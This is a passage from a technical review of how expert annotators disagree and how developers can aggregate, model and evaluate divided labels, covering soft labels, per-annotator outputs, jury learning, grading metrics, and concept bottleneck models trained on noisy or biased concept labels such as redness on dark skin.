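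*Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes a written version of this process. Three retina specialists independently agreed on 329 of 499 photographs. For each of the other 170, they held a written discussion in which every specialist had up to five turns. One source of disagreement was that new blood vessels were visible only with a particular colour filter switched on. Ten less specialised eye professionals later received feedback on their own mistakes, and those who also read the specialists' discussions understood the correct diagnoses better. But their accuracy on new photographs improved significantly for only one of four diseases.

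Discussion can't recover something that every annotator missed. Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, had pairs of annotators look for 22 persuasion techniques in memes and then agree on a final list with a third person. An expert in argumentation checked a sample every week. Kappa with the expert's labels ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 for the annotators' own labels and from 0.46 to 0.61 after discussion. The expert was re-labelling memes that had already been discussed, so some of this improvement may reflect the expert's reluctance to overrule a plausible label.

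Even after discussion, the annotators had missed 1,102 techniques and wrongly reported 706, according to the expert. The expert's feedback quickly reduced the wrong reports but had less effect on the omissions. Annotators did not reliably agree most with the expert in the weeks when they agreed most with each other.

Some recent datasets use discussion only for cases where annotators disagree. For *OSReward*, three annotators independently read the full records of 1,128 agent runs, decided whether the agent had succeeded in each, and wrote down their reasons. They agreed unanimously on 75%. Two senior reviewers examined each of the other 282 together and made the final decision. They could also discard runs with quality problems instead of labelling them, and 109 were removed this way. If all of these came from the disputed runs, as the description suggests, nearly four in ten disputed runs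 never received a final label.

Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" alpha of 0.797 for the first round of labels. An ordinary alpha could not have been higher than 0.67, because with yes-or-no labels and 75% unanimity, a sixth of all pairs of labels disagree. The senior reviewers' work was therefore important, but when the team re-examined 373 difficult runs for a harder version of the test, it still found 18 labels that were simply wrong.

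### Consensus through evidence, rank or fatigue

How far a unanimous label can be trusted depends on why the annotators agreed. In the in-person pilot for the 2019 sleep study, discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant technologists or those who seemed most expert, so Schaekermann and colleagues later hid everyone's identity. *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling* cites a study of hiring decisions in which people's reasons for changing their opinions ranged from real agreement to appeasement. It also cites research in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their assessments more often and felt more confident afterwards. Experts' confidence in an adjudicated label is therefore poor evidence that it is correct.

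The anonymous sleep panels left 37% of disputes unresolved, while the technologists who met in person left none. Social pressure may explain the difference, but so may the chance to answer each other as often as they liked. Neither study separated these two effects or measured fatigue, which would be easy to look for. If experts settle more disputes late in a session and give shorter reasons, tiredness is a likely cause. If the same person's view prevails across cases, rank or force of personality may be the reason, although that person may also be the best expert.

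A stronger test is to show a fresh panel the evidence that persuaded the first one, such as the lesion someone pointed out or the signal at a different scale, without revealing the first panel's verdict. If the new members independently reach the same label, the evidence probably explains the first panel's consensus. If they split as the first panel did at the start, that consensus reflected the group more than the case. The developer can run this test only after keeping the original labels and the reasons for every change.

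When experts apply different standards, somebody may have to choose one. Letting a senior person decide is less objectionable here, provided that the choice is stated openly. *OSReward*, for example, counts a run as a failure if the agent gives a correct answer without having obtained or checked it on the computer. Another team could reasonably have chosen a different rule. Because the rule is written down, annotators can apply it to every run, including those they would have agreed on without it, and anyone who uses the labels can see which standard was applied.

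## Training on the full spread of judgements

Voting and adjudication both end with one label per case. A developer can instead record how the experts divided and train the model on that. If seven of ten dermatologists say that a lesion has an atypical network, the soft label is 0.7. When the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average log loss over the ten answers is

loss = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

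A prediction of 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 1.39, because three of the ten experts gave an answer to which the model assigned a probability of only 0.01. If the developer recorded only the majority's "yes", the loss would be 0.36 for the prediction of 0.7 and 0.01 for the prediction of 0.99, so training would push the model towards certainty about a lesion that experts disagree about.

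Entering each expert's answer as a separate training example, seven labelled "yes" and three labelled "no", gives the same average loss. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports that these two simple strategies outperformed more complex ones in an extensive study.

Few projects can afford ten experts per case. If 70% of all qualified experts would say yes, the share among three of them has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 3), or about 0.26. The three would all agree on 37% of such cases, which would then look undisputed. Small panels also understate disagreement on average. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) notes that earlier work ignored this bias when estimating entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread. In the 70% example, the true entropy is 0.61, but panels of three would give an average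 of 0.40.

Small panels do less harm in training than in testing. A model trained on each panel's share of yes votes can still learn from many similar lesions that about 70% of experts say yes, because the panels' errors average out. With majority labels, a panel of three would say yes to 78% of such lesions and a panel of nine to 90%, so recruiting more experts moves the model further from the true share.

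Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label on three tasks in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They used KL divergence, which is the log loss minus the lowest possible loss, to measure how far the model's probabilities were from the annotators' shares. In the example above, the prediction of 0.99 has a divergence of 1.39 − 0.61 = 0.78.

| Task | Annotators per case | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
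|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| How polite is a text? | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| What does a photo show? | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Training on soft labels brought the models' probabilities closer to the spread of the annotators' judgements without a significant loss of accuracy. The paper's own figures give an average reduction in divergence of about 20%, not the 32% it reports, which is the reduction for photos alone. On the sentence task, the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is an improvement but falls far short of the paper's claim that models trained this way are uncertain "precisely where humans are".

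Collecting several labels per case can also help by correcting wrong ones. To separate this effect from that of training on soft labels, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 people relabel images of digits, about six per image. They trained models either on the new majority labels or on soft labels from the same answers. On handwritten digits that divided the annotators, soft labels that gave "unsure" answers half weight raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. The larger benefit was more realistic probabilities on difficult images. A handwritten digit has a right answer, the one the writer intended, so soft labels can be useful even when people disagree only because the writing is hard to read.

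### A separate output for each annotator

A soft label of 0.7 doesn't show which experts said no, or whether the same ones say no every time. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) kept this information by giving one model a separate output for each annotator. A shared part of the model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer for each annotator turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. Each final layer learns only from its annotator's labels, while the shared part learns from everyone's.

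They tested the design on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Each post had about three labels, and each annotator had labelled about 4,800 posts on average. A majority vote of the 18 predictions matched the annotators' majority better than a model trained directly on majority labels did (F1 of 59.5 against 57.3, out of 100). Training a separate model for each annotator scored lower than either, at 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

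The same problem appeared when Davani and colleagues used a separate output for each annotator to detect emotions. The design did worse than majority labels on four of six emotions when it included all 82 annotators, some of whom had supplied fewer than 100 labels. It did better on four of six when limited to the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, although the ranges of scores overlapped. The emotions were rare, and some annotators had never marked a given emotion in the training data, so their outputs for that emotion had no positive examples to learn from.

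Few panels of specialists supply that much data. HealthBench's 186 physicians made an average of 327 judgements each, and the three psychiatrists rated 360 responses each. A developer with so little data could group annotators who tend to agree and train one output per group. This method outperformed both majority labels and individual models in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026). But an expert with an unusual standard may end up in a group that doesn't share it.

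Separate outputs also help an overseer decide which cases to check. In the hate speech test, the variance among the 18 predictions (at most 0.25) averaged 0.049 when the majority was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. But some errors came with almost no disagreement, so an overseer who checked only contested cases would miss them.

### Choosing whose judgements count

Once a model can predict individual annotators, somebody has to decide whose predictions to use. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, leave this choice to the user, who might fill a jury of twelve with six women and six men, or give more seats to the people a comment targets. The system works in four steps:

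1. Predict how every annotator in the dataset would rate the new comment.
2. Fill the seats at random with annotators who fit the user's description, and average their predicted ratings.
3. Repeat the draw many times.
4. Report the median result, together with how much the juries varied.

The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. An overseer can use this to see whether a decision depends on one or two seats.

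Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. Most of the 17,280 annotators had rated only about 20 comments. The system can work with far fewer ratings per annotator than Davani and colleagues needed because it also learns from annotators with similar answers or backgrounds. Its predictions of individual ratings on new comments were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made one prediction for everybody. A version given the annotators' backgrounds but not their identities was off by 0.81, so background alone captured only part of what distinguished the annotators.

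Jury learning needs a record of who gave each label and of every characteristic the user might want to select by. A clinic could in principle choose a jury of only dermatologists who use the newer definition of an atypical network, but only if someone had recorded which definition each dermatologist used. The clinic would also need enough of these dermatologists to draw different juries.

The choice of jury matters in practice. When 16 moderators of online communities designed juries, the verdicts differed from a standard model's on 14% of comments. This shows that the standard model also favoured some views over others, although nobody had chosen which, but it doesn't show that the juries' verdicts were better.

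### Grading without a single right answer

A developer who trains on divided judgements also has to test against them, and the result depends on which measure the developer uses. The table shows four predictions for the lesion that seven of ten experts called atypical.

| Predicted chance of "yes" | Majority verdict | Log loss | Manhattan distance | Brier score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
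| 0.70 | Right | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | Tied | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | Right | 1.39 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) gives the formulas for two of these measures. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the model's probability for each label and the share of experts who chose it, and the soft Brier score adds up the squared differences.

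Accuracy against the majority treats predictions of 0.70 and 0.99 the same. Log loss separates them, but it ranks 0.30 above 0.99, even though 0.30 gets the majority wrong. A perfect prediction also scores 0.61 on this lesion and 0 on a unanimous one, so the average loss depends partly on how contested the test cases are. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same datasets, dropped log loss because of its counterintuitive properties and replaced it with Manhattan distance for unordered labels.

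*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model can score well on Manhattan distance in contested cases by predicting about 0.5 for everything, since the experts' shares are also close to 0.5. With few raters, Manhattan distance also favours overconfident predictions. If 70% of experts would say yes and five of them label each case, a prediction of 0.8 has the lowest expected distance. With one expert per case, a prediction of 1 does. The Brier score avoids this overconfidence because its expected value is lowest at 0.7 regardless of the number of experts.

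Researchers also check whether a model's predictions have high entropy on the same cases as the experts' judgements. This tests whether the model's uncertainty matches the experts' disagreement, but not whether both favour the same verdict. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same entropy, so a model that reversed every verdict could score perfectly. Expected calibration error is the usual test of whether a model's confidence is realistic. Pavlovic and colleagues reject it for contested cases because it considers only the most likely label.

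For ratings on a scale, the Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn the model's distribution into the experts', so it penalises near misses less than large errors. Its maximum depends on the length of the scale, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

None of these measures shows whether the model's advice is good. If 55% of experts would biopsy a lesion and the model predicts 45%, the model scores well on most of the measures, but a clinic that follows the predicted majority would skip a biopsy that most experts would do.

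Reliable comparisons also need many more raters than most test sets have. In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a test with 1,000 cases needed at least 25 raters per case to distinguish two models by their mean absolute error. Even 25 may be too few, because each rater's habits affect many cases. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters per case for one dataset rose from 40 to 100.

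### The shared tasks

The 2025 edition of the shared tasks covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and the sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI*. Teams could predict the share of annotators who chose each label, the label each annotator chose, or both. The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's label first and derived the shares from those predictions. One of them, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave a language model ten of an annotator's earlier labels and had it predict that person's label for a new case.

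The winning team found that examples of an annotator's past labels greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other background information made almost no difference. Nationality and ethnicity did help one team that used a smaller model. An expert's past labels are probably more useful to a developer than a description of the expert, which fits the results of jury learning.

Predicting individual annotators' labels remained difficult when there were many annotators. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, always guessing the most frequent label gave an error rate of 31.6%. The winner's error rate was 28.9%, and no other team did significantly better than guessing. On the sentence pairs, which had only four annotators, the best error rate was 12%, compared with 35% for guessing. But the leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, which can reveal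 the label.

The irony scores for predicted shares also show how small panels limit what a test can measure. The best Manhattan distance was 0.42, against 0.52 for always predicting the most frequent distribution. The dataset has about five labels per case. If 70% of all annotators would call a case "ironic", a model that predicted exactly 0.7 would still score 0.35 on average, because the five who labelled it would rarely split 70/30.

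Every annotator in the test data was also in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system can predict a new annotator's judgements. A hospital would face this problem whenever it hired a doctor. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), which describes the previous edition, left open whether modelling individual annotators is useful at all, and Leonardelli and colleagues still list this as a question for further research.

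### Emergency physicians and divided cases

Most of these tests used lay annotators. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, used emergency physicians, who read descriptions of people's problems and judged how urgently they needed care. The four levels were monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Five physicians from a group of 20 independently rated each of 667 cases. The team classed 450 of these as consensus cases and the other 217, where the ratings differed more, as ambiguous. It also added 247 cases to the consensus set using labels from earlier datasets, without testing whether the new panel agreed on them.

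On the 527 consensus cases with a single clear level, 12 language models chose that level between 53% and 85% of the time. In the other 170, two neighbouring levels were acceptable, and the team checked whether a model chose either one. This is a simple way to grade cases with no single right answer, but it requires experts to say which answers they would accept as well as which they prefer.

For the ambiguous cases, the team asked each model the same question five times and compared the spread of its answers with the physicians'. The average Wasserstein distance ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 levels, and the models' answers were generally less spread out than the physicians'. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ignores the order of the levels, ranked the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro did relatively well on it but had the worst Wasserstein distance.

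Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that no model closely matches the physicians, but two panels of physicians wouldn't closely match each other either. Suppose 30% of physicians would advise a visit within weeks, 40% within 48 hours and 30% the emergency department. Two panels of five would then differ by about 0.45 levels on average. The models' distances from the physicians are about twice that, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The team also selected these cases because the first panel was divided, and a second panel would probably have been less divided.

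The comparison also mixes two kinds of variation. Five answers from one model reflect its occasion noise, while five physicians also differ in their standards. A model could give the same advice every time and still predict that physicians would disagree. Asking it to estimate how many physicians would choose each level would test this ability more directly.

In another test, the team showed GPT-5.4 all five ratings and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose a level. A physician reviewed 20 of the most divided cases and agreed with the model's choice in only 10 and with the panel's median in 6. But the physician rated the model's account of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in every case. An accurate account of what is in dispute may be more useful to an overseer than another rating.

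### Whether the differences last

The main objection to preserving disagreement is that it may be mere inconsistency. Kraus and Kroll (2025) note in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that some of the disagreement is careless error, even when a task draws on people's own beliefs.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether people's ratings of chatbot exchanges and prompts reflect real preferences. In one dataset, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, with both exchanges in each pair rated by the same person on a scale from 0 to 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

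They used a second dataset to test the effect of wording. When people rated the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning, 71% of the score pairs were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange clearly different scores. They attributed 57% to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion, and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. They based these classifications largely on the content of the exchange, reasoning, for example, that a greeting offers little basis for an opinion. This is plausible but isn't independent evidence of what the raters thought. The 57% also applies only to ratings that were already inconsistent, so it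 doesn't mean that most feedback reflects no real opinion.

Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent raters. The rating scale may explain part of this difference. Someone who gives almost everything a 95 has little room to vary and will look consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. Filtering by consistency could therefore remove people with moderate views along with careless raters. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

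Experts' inconsistency with their own judgements is a bigger problem for annotator-specific models than for soft labels. If experts change their minds about a borderline lesion, a label of 0.7 still correctly marks the case as uncertain. Carelessness distorts soft labels, but often only slightly. If experts click at random on 10% of cases, a clear "yes" becomes about 0.95. Training a separate output for each expert is worthwhile only if experts disagree with each other more than they disagree with their own earlier judgements of the same cases.

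Repeat labelling can test this. Suppose one expert would say yes to a case with probability a and another with probability b, and neither remembers her first answer. Then

disagreement between them − their average disagreement with themselves = (a − b)²

If two experts disagree on 30% of cases and each contradicts herself on 28%, the average squared difference between their probabilities is only 0.02, a typical gap of 0.14. If each contradicts herself on only 6%, the typical gap is 0.49, and a model given the expert's identity can predict much more. The estimate needs a fair number of repeated cases. With 100, a self-contradiction rate of 15% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points.

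In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), 19 raters judged some of the same conversations in two phases, and 11 of them contradicted themselves at least ten times. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) points out that the four annotators in *VariErr NLI* used the three labels in different proportions. Those differences come from one round of labelling and might not appear in the next.

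Predictions provide better evidence. Jury learning predicted ratings of new comments more accurately when its model included the annotator's identity, so each annotator's tendencies must carry over from one comment to another. But if people rated all their comments in one sitting, those tendencies could reflect a temporary mood. A stricter test would be to train a model on experts' labels from one session and predict the same experts' labels for new cases weeks later. Individual differences are worth modelling only if including the expert's identity still improves those predictions.

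Even a consistent difference between experts can be a mistake. A radiologist who always reads a scale backwards would pass every consistency test, as would a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader. Before training a separate output, the developer should show the experts the definition, any facts they lacked and their colleagues' reasons, then have them label the cases again. If the difference disappears, the developer should correct the labels or the instructions. If it remains, the experts probably have different standards, and a separate output can preserve them.

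## Concept models when the concepts are disputed

Most concept bottleneck models have one output per concept, not one per expert, so developers have to reduce conflicting ratings to a single number before training. *Concept-based Explainable Malignancy Scoring on Pulmonary Nodules in CT Images* (Dumaev, Molodyakov and Utkin, 2024) uses the mean of up to four radiologists' ratings as the ground truth for lung nodules. It describes the spiculation scale as running from none to marked. Shen and colleagues describe the same scale as running from marked to none, so a rating of 5 has opposite meanings in the two descriptions.

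The model itself has two parts. A concept predictor, g, takes an image or text x and gives each concept a probability ĉ. The head, f, then computes the answer ŷ from those probabilities alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The head is often just a weighted sum. For a yes-or-no answer it can be written as

score = w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + … + b

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training minimises a loss with two terms, which Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, give in this form:

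loss = answer loss + λ × concept loss

The concept loss is the log loss from the previous section, −c ln(ĉ) − (1 − c) ln(1 − ĉ), summed over the concepts. Here c is the recorded label, and λ sets how much weight the concepts get relative to the answer.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, developers train them separately, so the head learns from the recorded concept labels. In sequential training, the head learns from the trained concept predictor's output. In joint training, both parts learn together from the combined loss.

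In joint training, the answer also shapes the concepts, and it has most influence over the disputed ones. Suppose the training data contain many lesions that split dermatologists evenly, half of them labelled "atypical network: present" and half "absent". Each label pulls the concept towards itself with a strength equal to the gap between c and ĉ, so at ĉ = 0.5 the pulls cancel out. The answer adds a pull of its own:

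(y − ŷ) × w × ĉ(1 − ĉ)

If doctors biopsied a lesion (y = 1), the model gives a biopsy a probability of 0.6, and the concept's weight is 2, then this pull is 0.4 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.2 for a concept at 0.5 and only 0.008 for one at 0.99. At 0.5 the concept labels don't counteract the pull, so the output called "atypical network" drifts towards predicting whether a lesion gets a biopsy. Independent and sequential training avoid this drift because the answer never influences the concept predictor. Pugnana's team mostly used independent training for this reason, although it tends to be slightly less accurate.

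### Random flips and real disputes

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measures the damage that wrong concept labels do by randomly flipping labels in CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Concept labels flipped | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
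|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% |

Flipping 40% of the labels left the model almost unable to identify bird species, although its concept accuracy fell by only 11 percentage points. Most of that loss was in about 23% of the concepts, which Park and colleagues call susceptible because they lost more accuracy than the average concept. At 40% noise, the model was right about these concepts 40% of the time and about the others 99% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the model's answer were all susceptible.

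Rare concepts may be especially vulnerable to labeling errors. If 10% of photographs show a feature and 40% of the labels are flipped, 6% of all photographs carry a correct "present" label and 36% carry a wrong one, so six out of seven "present" labels are wrong.

Noisy labels also reduce the weight the head gives each concept, which is why correcting every concept afterwards did not fully repair the model. Suppose doctors biopsy 80% of lesions that have a feature and 20% of those that don't, and that half of all lesions have it. A head trained on clean labels gives the feature a weight of about 2.8. With 20% of the labels flipped, the weight falls to 1.5, and with 40% flipped, to 0.5. When a doctor later corrects the concept, the prediction therefore changes less than it would if the head had been trained on clean labels.

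Flipping 40% of labels is an extreme test. If two experts each mislabelled 40% of cases at random for a feature present in half the cases, their kappa would be 0.04. The kappa of 0.42 that dermatologists reached for atypical network corresponds to each of them mislabelling about 18% of cases at random.

Expert disputes also differ from random label flips. Random flips affect easy and hard cases alike, and their effects largely average out with enough examples. Disputes cluster on borderline cases, where either label is roughly correct. But when some experts apply a stricter definition, their labels all differ from the others in the same direction, and more examples won't remove the difference. Simulating disputes with random flips therefore probably overstates how much accuracy a model loses, and it can't show whose definition the model learns.

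Penaloza and colleagues flipped labels in a more realistic pattern, based on how certain CUB's annotators had said they were, from 1 (least certain) to 4 (most certain). They flipped 10% of the labels rated 4, 20% of those rated 3, 30% of those rated 2 and 40% of those rated 1. The accuracy of a standard, jointly trained model fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%, which is within the reported variation between runs.

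This test doesn't show that realistic noise is harmless. Every label in it had at least a 10% chance of being flipped, and in Park's experiments, flipping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. The pattern of the noise can't explain why more noise did less damage, but the training method may, since joint training allows correct species labels to compensate for wrong concept labels.

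A further test supports this explanation. Penaloza's team swapped labels within groups of related concepts, such as recording a red wing as brown. With 40% of the groups altered, the model still named 68.2% of birds correctly, but the AUC for its concepts fell from 0.94 to 0.65. AUC is the chance that the model scores a photograph with the concept above one without it, and 0.5 is guessing. Someone who monitored only the model's answers would have noticed a modest decline in accuracy, but not that its concepts were now often misleading.

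The paper's remedy is to draw a concept value from the model's own prediction and update the model only if that value differs from the recorded label. With noise scaled to certainty, accuracy was 79.3%. The method is useful against careless errors but distorts real disagreement. If 70% of experts would say "present", ordinary training on their individual labels settles at a predicted probability, ĉ, of 0.70. Under the paper's update formula, the new method settles at about 0.60, where 0.7 × (1 − ĉ)² equals 0.3 × ĉ².

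### Concepts that nobody can see

Even without added noise, many CUB labels don't match their photographs. Each photograph originally had labels from one crowd worker. Koh and colleagues then took a majority vote across each species' photographs and gave them all the same labels. The vote therefore combines single opinions about many different birds rather than several opinions about the same bird.

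*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the species labels agree with the original ones on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% when the worker was "definitely" sure, so hesitant labelling explains little of the gap. Some photographs lack the necessary information because the relevant part of the bird is hidden. In others, the bird differs from most of its species, for example because the sexes have different plumage. Workers also made errors, such as describing the tail in a photograph that shows only a head.

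The vote lets a model score well on concepts that aren't visible. If a species has grey legs that are hidden in 40% of its photographs, the training label is still "grey legs" for all of them. A model that predicted grey legs only when it could detect them would be marked wrong on that 40%, while one that identified the species by its head and had learned its leg colour would be right every time. Training therefore favours identifying the species first and inferring the concepts from it, the reverse of what a concept bottleneck model is meant to do.

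The scores fit this account. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would match about 82% of the species labels, but the audited models matched about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers using only the workers' labels for each photograph. The best one named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, whereas a standard concept bottleneck model trained on the species labels reached 72.6%. The 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, because the workers made mistakes and an image contains finer detail than yes-or-no labels. Still, much of the model's accuracy seems to come from something other than the concepts as people would judge them.

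The audit looked for that source by restricting how much of the image the concept predictor could use for each concept. A simple classifier could recover the species from the concept scores 72% of the time when the predictor could use the whole image, and 43% of the time when it was limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels. The restricted model used a different network, which may account for part of the drop.

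Even with small patches, the model often relied on the wrong part of the image. When it was trained on species labels, the restricted model's strongest evidence for head concepts was near the head in 80% of cases, but its strongest evidence for body concepts was near the right part in only 18%. It often used the head to predict the body's colour. Training on labels for individual photographs made the figures more even, at 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

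The team also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a probability, the concept's probability fell by only 0.03 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A person reading the concept probabilities would have seen almost no sign that the evidence was gone.

This undermines corrections too. If the score for "grey legs" tracks the species, the head learns to treat it as evidence of species. Someone who looks at the legs and changes the score is entering a different kind of information from what the head learned to use. Saralajew's team did not test corrections directly, but their finding changes the meaning of Park's best result, 99.8% accuracy after correcting every concept. Park's team followed Koh's set-up, in which the "correct" values are the species labels, so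 a full set of corrections practically gives the model the species. People who reported only what they could see would give it much less information about the species.

Medical labels can reflect the diagnosis in the same way. The 14 dermatologists who labelled the training images for Chanda and colleagues already knew each diagnosis, so a model could predict their concept labels well partly by recognising melanoma.

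### Redness on dark skin

Experts can also agree on a label because the same feature is hard for all of them to see. SkinCon is a set of 3,230 photographs of skin disease labelled with 48 clinical concepts. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared its labels for light and dark skin within the same disease, after removing near-duplicate photographs.

The odds that a photograph was labelled with erythema, or redness, were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin (interval 0.08 to 0.23). If annotators marked redness in 60% of the light-skin photographs of a disease, that ratio would imply they marked it in about 20% of the dark-skin ones. The odds of a label for darker or lighter patches of skin were higher for dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5 respectively. Labels for papules and scale, which don't depend on colour, showed no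 clear difference.

A concept model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on photographs outside its training data. Its odds ratio for redness was 0.25, or 0.17 when the team converted its probabilities into yes-or-no labels. The model did not receive the patients' skin type as an input, so it must have learned the pattern from the images.

The redness gap is most likely due to missing information. Redness has less contrast against dark skin and can look violet, so annotators may have missed it in photographs. Li and colleagues tried to confirm this with captions that dermatologists had checked, but only 109 images were suitable and the result was inconclusive. The dermatologists had also seen the same photographs, so they could have missed the same signs. The difference in pigmentation may be partly real, because inflammation more often leaves dark marks on darker skin.

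Automatic checks for wrong labels did not help. The team tested three methods on finding redness that the captions mentioned but SkinCon had marked as absent. Their AUCs were 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65, all below the 0.72 that the team got by ignoring the image and using only how often SkinCon recorded redness for each disease. Two of the methods look for labels that differ from the model's predictions, so they miss omissions that the model has learned to reproduce. One of them was also 3 to 4.3 times as likely to flag a "present" label for redness on dark skin as on light skin. An auditor who acted on those flags would have deleted more of the few redness labels that dark-skinned patients had.

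The audit covers only one model and one dataset, which had just 242 photographs of dark skin after duplicates were removed. But it identifies a problem that neither voting nor corrections made from a photograph can solve. Three dermatologists looking at the same photograph may all miss the redness, and so may the clinician who later checks the model's concepts. Examining some patients in person would give an independent check.

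### Corrections from people who are unsure

In an intervention, a person replaces the model's prediction with their own value (ĉᵢ ← cᵢ), usually a definite yes or no. Collins and colleagues let people enter a probability instead, such as 0.7 for "probably present".

In simulations with chest X-rays and handwritten digits, uncertain corrections helped much less than definite ones because the models had been trained only on definite labels. Training with some uncertain labels restored part of the benefit, but too many made the models worse.

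People rarely express doubt as a number. CUB's workers chose between words such as "guessing", "probably" and "definitely", and someone has to convert these into probabilities before the model can use them. When Collins's team tried different probabilities for "probably", the model's accuracy after corrections sometimes changed dramatically. The results also depended on which options the doubt covered. A worker may be sure that a beak isn't rounded but unsure whether it is dagger-shaped or merely pointed. Spreading the doubt over every shape misrepresents that judgement, and in the tests it made the corrections substantially less useful.

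To collect better data, the team asked 89 people to describe two birds each. For each of 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour, each participant gave a probability to every option they found plausible. The 4,984 resulting labels are called CUB-S. People tended to set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100. When the team entered these labels as corrections, some changed a wrong answer to a right one, and others changed a right answer to a wrong one.

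The labels in CUB-S are probably better than the comparison suggests. Collins's team judged accuracy against averages for the whole species, while warning that these were not definitive. An annotator who cannot see a bird's tail and gives two tail shapes 50% each is being sensible, but counts as poorly calibrated if the species always has one of them. The annotators were also crowd workers, so doctors' errors may be larger or smaller.

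Replacing the model's value with the person's is a crude rule. If the model gives "atypical network" a probability of 0.9 and a dermatologist enters 0.7, her correction lowers the score even though she agrees that the network is probably atypical. If the two estimates were based on independent evidence and even prior odds, the combined probability would be about 0.95. Both are based on the same image, so 0.95 is too high, but using 0.7 discards the model's evidence altogether.

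A language model can take words such as "probably" as input without anyone first converting them to numbers. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) gave three language models CUB workers' descriptions of a bird and asked them to choose among seven to nine species. Adding "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" to each feature raised macro-F1 by 2 to 8 percentage points. The benefit was smaller for models that also received the photograph. This approach leaves open how the language model interprets the added words.

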